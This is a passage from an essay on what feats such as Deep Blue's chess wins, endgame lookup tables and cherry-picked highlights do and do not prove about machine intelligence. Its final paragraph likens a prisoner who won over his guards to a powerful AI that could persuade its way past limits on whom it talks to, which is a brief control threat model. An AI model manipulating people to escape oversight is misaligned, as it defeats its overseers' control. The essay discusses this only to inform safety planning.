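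Both views start from the same three statements, which Shannon had more or less set out in 1950:

1. Playing chess very well requires thought.
2. This machine plays chess very well.
3. Therefore this machine thinks.

The conclusion follows from the first two statements, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. After 1997 nobody could reject the second. We need evidence about the machine beyond the win itself to decide whether to accept the conclusion or reject the first statement.

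Between Deep Blue's two matches against Kasparov, the computer scientist Ernest Davis noted in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it couldn't answer the simplest questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. It couldn't learn or explain what checkmate is. It could only produce excellent moves. These limits are a good reason to give up the first statement, and that reason has nothing to do with prejudice against machines.

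The charge of moving goalposts is fairer when a critic has no such evidence and objects only that the machine is calculating. All computer programs calculate, so this objection would apply equally to a program that really did think. It also matters whether the critic named the next test before or after machines began to fail it. If a test is chosen because machines can't pass it yet, they will eventually pass it, and people will learn little from the result.

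Ernest Davis thought events had disproved Hofstadter's guess but that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step back from the game, work out Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploit them. That example no longer held after he lost in 1997, but Davis had already argued that a reasoner who can step back would remain far more adaptable than one who can't, even if machines became unbeatable at chess.

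Hofstadter expected that only a machine capable of general conversation would play great chess, but the two abilities arrived separately, in very different machines. Language models have since learned to discuss poetry and explain checkmate, which Deep Blue could not do, but they play chess much worse than it did. In ChessArena, they lost every game to an engine that imitates amateurs.

### How such thresholds fail

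A feat astonishes people when it goes far beyond what they could do themselves. Thresholds that people choose because they are astonishing therefore tend to miss tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, such as clearing a table.

Thresholds based on such feats also don't account for what kind of system is performing. Regan describes a 1978 contest in which the grandmaster Walter Browne had a king and queen against the king and rook of Belle, Ken Thompson's chess machine. Experts believed that the rook should stay close to its king. Belle moved its rook away, and Browne failed to capture it within the 50 moves allowed. After long study he tried again and succeeded on the 50th move.

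Thompson had calculated every position of this ending in advance and stored the results, so Belle only had to look up its moves. Its defence looked like genius, but in a full game it was weaker than many human masters. Someone who knew only the moves would have badly overrated it, and would make the same mistake with a language model that plays a faultless blindfold game after loading a chess library.

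Feats also tend to show a performer at their best. Highlights of Rainbolt's guesses leave out the failures, and Sakana AI picked the four blindfold games it published. Kasparov saw intelligence in a single pawn move by a machine that went on to lose the match. Comparing a person's best with a machine's average can also be unfair to the machine. Expertium suggested that a language model would reach Rainbolt's level when its average score matched Rainbolt's best, but Rainbolt himself wouldn't always score that high.

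The last weakness is that a feat is no evidence of transfer, the ability to carry success at one task over to others. People assume transfer because a person who is brilliant at chess seems likely to be clever in general. Simon and Newell held a more careful version of this view. They distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state exactly and solve by known methods, from ill-structured ones, such as how to judge a school system. Most of the important decisions in business are ill-structured. They believed computers were learning to solve problems by rules of thumb, as people do, and that these methods would work for both chess and management.

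Deep Blue's success didn't carry over to other problems because its builders relied heavily on fast search, which works only when someone can write down the rules and the goal. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study to learn about heredity in general. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, later complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. Regan agrees that computer chess gave up its original aim of understanding the human mind, but credits it with advances in search and parallel computing.

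A fully stated threshold can avoid some of these problems. In the comments, Expertium suggested a few abilities that language models might gain next, including identifying a book's author from a single paragraph with 99% accuracy. This is a better threshold than "can do what Rainbolt does" because it includes a success rate. People would also need to specify how many authors there are to choose from, whether the model has seen the books before, and whether it can search the web.

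### What a feat does prove

A single success under honest conditions proves that a feat is possible, even if it came on the performer's best day. Such successes have settled several arguments. Deep Thought's win over Larsen refuted Kasparov's "No way", and Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's claim about programs that only play chess.

One model's failure doesn't prove that language models will always fail. In a 2025 test, o3 lost track of long games, but a year later a system built from newer models played to checkmate from the moves alone.

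Human feats prove in the same way that something is possible. Wiltshire's drawing shows that a physical object, a brain weighing about 1.5 kilograms, can take in a city in 20 minutes and reproduce much of it. The feat therefore breaks no law of physics, and a machine might do the same or better. This part of Expertium's argument survives all the objections. It establishes a minimum for what is achievable, but it doesn't show when a machine will match the feat or give any reason to think that a particular machine will.

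How much a possibility matters depends on the decision. An employer who wants to hand over routine work needs to know how often a model succeeds, and its best result is nearly useless for that. A prison designer has to consider the best that any prisoner might do. Nechayev won over his guards, so a prison that relies only on the guards' loyalty isn't secure, however rare such prisoners are. Likewise, one well-documented case of extraordinary persuasion is worth taking seriously for people who plan to control a powerful AI by limiting whom it can talk to. Finnveden's questions about what Guzmán and Voss actually did are the right ones to ask first.
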